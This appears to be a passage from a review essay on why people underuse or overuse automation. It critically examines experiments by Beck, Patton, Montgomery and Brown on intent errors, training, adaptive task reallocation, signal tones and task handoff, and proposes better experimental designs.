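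Feedback can correct a choice only if the person made it because they lacked information. Of the causes of misuse and disuse that Beck and colleagues had listed, feedback could therefore remedy appraisal errors, in which a person misjudges the options, but not what were later called intent errors, in which a person knowingly chooses the worse option. An operator who knows that the controller does the job better, but runs the pump by hand out of pride, would learn nothing new from a chart of the controller's record.

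In *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) tried to isolate intent errors by giving people the error counts and varying their personal stake. People with a personal stake could rely on their own performance or on an automated device, while the others could rely on another person or on the device. Those with a personal stake were more prone to disuse and less prone to misuse. The researchers call this unwillingness to use automation a John Henry effect, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill.

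The experiment shows that the choice depends on more than the error counts. It does not show that people with a stake rejected the device despite believing it would do better. A person who has made 40 errors may expect to make fewer next time, because they have had practice or remember careless slips, and they would be less likely to make these allowances for a stranger. That would still be an appraisal error, but about future performance. Asking people to predict both scores before they choose would help distinguish the two kinds of error. Among those who then choose themselves, only the people who predicted that the device would win have made an intent error.

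A smaller personal stake would not necessarily improve people's decisions either. Since the stake increased disuse and reduced misuse, removing it should do the reverse: people would use the device more when it was better, but also when it was worse. Let p be the share of situations in which the automation is better, and suppose that removing the stake lowers the rate of disuse by d and raises the rate of misuse by m. If the two errors are equally costly, removing the stake helps only if

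pd > (1 − p)m.

If d and m are equal, the automation has to be better more than half of the time. At a station where the controller often fails, a proud operator might do better than an indifferent one. Beck and colleagues leave interventions against intent errors for later work. Such an intervention would need to make people want the better option, whichever it is.

Dzindolet and colleagues make conflicting predictions about whether higher pay would reduce disuse. Their framework predicts that people with more to gain will put more effort into the task and rely less on the aid, which can lead to disuse. But in the same report, they predict that larger rewards and penalties would have reduced disuse in the photograph experiments. Those experiments did not vary the rewards, so they can't show which prediction is right. Participants may have cared more about their pride than about 50 cents,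 so repeating the choice with $50 at stake would be a useful test.

### Training people to switch or to use the aid

Training could reduce disuse by letting people see for themselves what the automation can do. It might also lead them to switch more often. In the best-known example, a 1995 experiment by Harris and colleagues, people with long training changed levels more often than newcomers. But by Patton's account the experiment had only ten participants, so if the two groups were equal in size, one person who switched unusually often would have made up a fifth of a group.

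Operators who switch more often may also time their switches better or worse. Suppose conditions change four times during a shift. A trained operator who switches four times, once soon after each change, has responded correctly to all of them. Another who switches twelve times may have followed each change but then switched away and back again. Both switch more often than a newcomer who switches once, but only the first has clearly learned when to switch.

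Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, tried a more direct form of training. Participants gathered evidence about how ships were moving, with help from a machine-learning aid. At first they had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid heavily, but afterwards they could decide how much evidence to collect and when to turn the aid on.

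Once free to choose, people collected less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required. Some drop was to be expected, because people required to use an aid at a very high rate can hardly use it more when the requirement ends, so the drop alone doesn't show that the training wore off. A fair test would compare them with people who had the same free choice without the required period. If that second group used the aid even less, the training would have had an effect even though use fell.

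People performed better in the free-choice trials than in trials without the aid, and Patton and colleagues call the approach promising. But the aid itself may have produced the improvement, regardless of what the training had taught people about when to use it. The training also covered two habits, collecting evidence and using the aid, so people may have improved mainly by looking longer before they decided. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could require one group to use the aid heavily, another to collect a lot of evidence, and a third to do both.

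Requiring people to use an aid has an advantage over describing it to them, because it lets them observe a mode that would otherwise stay hidden, as in Gao and Lee's model. A rule that every pump operator must run the controller for the first half-hour each day would show them how well it works. But the operators might also learn to leave it on. To find out, the experimenter would have to make the aid worse once its use was optional, and see whether people who had been required to use it turned it off as promptly as people who had not.

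### Letting the computer change the mode

Adaptive automation removes the need to persuade anyone. It might keep the pump in the better mode throughout a shift even if the operator would have chosen wrongly every time. This would be good for the station, but it would not show that the operator's decision could change, because the operator never made it.

*Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001), a report for NASA, compared several ways of sharing control between a person and a computer. Seventeen students who had passed a qualifying test kept the water in two reservoirs between an upper and a lower limit. They also clicked on a bar whenever it turned red, and reset any of four gauges that rose too high. The students always handled the reservoirs and the bar, but the computer could take over the gauges.

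In one condition, students turned the automation on and off themselves. In the others, the computer took over the gauges when performance slipped. Under the simpler rule, it took over when a reservoir left its limits. Under the stricter rule, it also took over when the student missed more than 10 per cent of the high gauges, or was four times in a row unusually slow to click on the bar. Montgomery tested two versions of each rule. In one, the computer gave the gauges back once performance recovered, and in the other, the student had to press a key to take them back.

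Students who controlled the automation themselves hardly used it, with the gauges automated for an average of only 19 updates of the display in each period of work. They also used it no more when the reservoirs became harder to control. Taken alone, this looks like a failure to switch when conditions changed. But students earned 20 points for each high gauge that they reset, lost 20 for each one that they missed, and got nothing for gauges that the computer reset. High gauges came up about 0.42 times per update, and students in this condition caught 86 per cent of them. By hand, the gauges were therefore worth about

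0.42 × (0.86 × 20 − 0.14 × 20) = 6 points

per update, against nothing in automation. Montgomery had also told the students that they could earn more by keeping the gauges, provided that they stayed accurate and avoided emergency shutdowns. Handing over the gauges did not improve their control of the reservoirs, so there was little reason to do it even when the reservoirs were difficult.

The versions in which the computer took over provide more evidence about persistence. Montgomery published the scores with and without an extra 8.4 points for every automated update, so dividing the difference by 8.4 gives the approximate number of automated updates. Under the simpler rule, the gauges were automated for about 17 updates when the computer gave them back, and for about 43 when the student had to take them back. Both versions used the same rule for taking over, so the difference must have come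 from how long the gauges stayed automated afterwards.

These students kept the gauges under manual control when they could choose from the start, but left them automated when the computer had taken over. They could have taken back control with one key press, which would usually have earned them points. They may have preferred whichever mode was running, or been too busy with the reservoirs to think about the gauges. They may also have been waiting to make sure the reservoirs had settled, or have expected the computer to take over again after the next mistake. They stuck with the computer's choice much as people might stick with their own early choice.

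Whether this was a mistake is less clear. Students who had to take the gauges back under the simpler rule scored 1,570 points on average, compared with 1,714 for those who controlled the automation themselves, but the difference was not significant. Those under the stricter rule averaged 1,367, which was significantly lower. Nearly all of that gap disappears when the computer's resets also earn points, so these students scored lower mainly because automated work earned nothing.

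Students under the stricter rule may also have had little chance to keep control of the gauges. When they controlled the automation themselves, they missed about 14 per cent of the high gauges, more than the 10 per cent that made the computer take over. Someone with that error rate could have repeatedly taken back control and lost it each time. A record of key presses would show how often this happened.

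Changing the mode for people also made them less sure which mode they were in. Montgomery counted how often students pressed a gauge key while the computer was already handling the gauges. They did this in 1.4 per cent of automated updates when they controlled the automation themselves, 6.1 per cent when only the computer could turn it on, and 9.4 per cent when the computer turned it both on and off. These errors did no harm in the experiment, but a pump operator who doesn't realise that the pump is back under manual control could let the tank overflow.

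An experimenter could test whether automatic changes teach people when to switch by letting them control the automation themselves, then having the computer control it for a while, and finally giving control back. If people had learned, their timing should be better in the last part than in the first. Montgomery's students worked under all the conditions in a random order, and the analysis averages over that order, so it doesn't test for this learning.

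### Signals that leave the choice to the person

In Montgomery's second experiment, eighteen other students did the same tasks and kept control of the decision. In some periods, the computer only sounded a tone when it was time to automate the gauges or take them back, and the student pressed the key. If a student ignored the tone and performance stayed beyond the limit, the mode display changed from white to blue, then to green, yellow and red.

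| Who changed the mode | Updates with the gauges automated | High gauges reset | Average time to click on the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student alone | 20 | 86% | 1.39 seconds |
| The student, after a signal | 39 | 90% | 1.31 seconds |
| The computer turned automation on, the student turned it off | 63 | 95% | 1.19 seconds |

Students used the automation for nearly twice as long with signal tones as when they decided alone. This is better evidence that a decision can change than any result from the automatic conditions, because the students could have ignored the tones. It also suggests that they had not rejected automation on principle.

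But the figures do not show that the signals improved the students' timing. Montgomery measured how long the gauges were automated, not how many signals the students followed or how soon. A student could have followed each signal at once, or only when the display turned red. The tone was also an instruction, so it may have reminded students to choose, persuaded them, or both. An experimenter could separate these effects by sounding, at the same moments, a neutral tone that means only "choose again".

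In half of the conditions with automatic changes or signals, the computer acted as soon as performance passed a limit, and in the other half it waited until performance had been beyond the limit for two updates in a row. Waiting reduced the average time in automation from 57 updates to 45 and raised the average score from 1,377 to 1,577 points. Some of the slips that triggered the quicker rule had probably passed by the next update. But the difference in score was no longer significant once Montgomery gave credit for gauges that the computer reset, so the scoring again explains part of it.

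Each period lasted less than ten minutes, and nobody tested the students after the signals stopped. A pump operator who follows a tone for a month may learn to notice the conditions that trigger it, or may stop looking at the tank and wait for the tone. An observer could not tell which had happened while the tone still worked.

### An alert about a second fire

Knowing there is more work to do might also make people delegate more, even if nobody suggests delegating. *Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation* (Brown, Folger and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a computer game in which 20 military officers and civilian employees fought a forest fire. Participants moved the fire trucks and typed messages asking an automated agent to refill the trucks with water. The agent was really a researcher in another room, following a script.

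In each ten-minute scenario, a second fire broke out and the agent announced it in the chat window. Only four of the first ten participants noticed. For the other ten, the person running the session told anyone who had not reacted after five minutes to check the chat. Everyone in this group therefore knew about the second fire, but they did not hand over significantly more tasks than the first group.

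The cue told people about the fire but did not mention delegation, so the study doesn't test the effect of prompting people to reconsider how they divide the work. It does suggest that noticing extra work doesn't have a very large effect on how much people delegate. Each group had ten people, some of whom had seen the fire without help, so the study could easily have missed a smaller effect. The researchers also added the cue after watching the first ten people, instead of assigning people to groups at random.

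Displaying more information may not improve people's decisions, because they may not read it. The first group had the announcement on the screen, but the chat window made no sound and most people were too busy with the first fire to read it. A display of how well the pump controller is doing could fail for the same reason.

Changes in the agent itself had a clearer effect. People could request only one refill per message in the first scenario, up to two in the second, and up to three in the third. The median number of tasks handed over rose from 14 in the first scenario to 20.5 in the third, but the number of messages stayed at 14 or 15. People seem to have asked for help about as often but requested more each time. They did not use the new capacity fully, since 20.5 tasks in 15 messages is only about 1.4 per message.

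Part of this increase may have come from practice, because everyone received the three versions in the same order. The increase is also not evidence about switching, because the agent stopped when it had done what a message asked, so participants made a new decision each time. The pump controller, by contrast, would have kept running until somebody turned it off.
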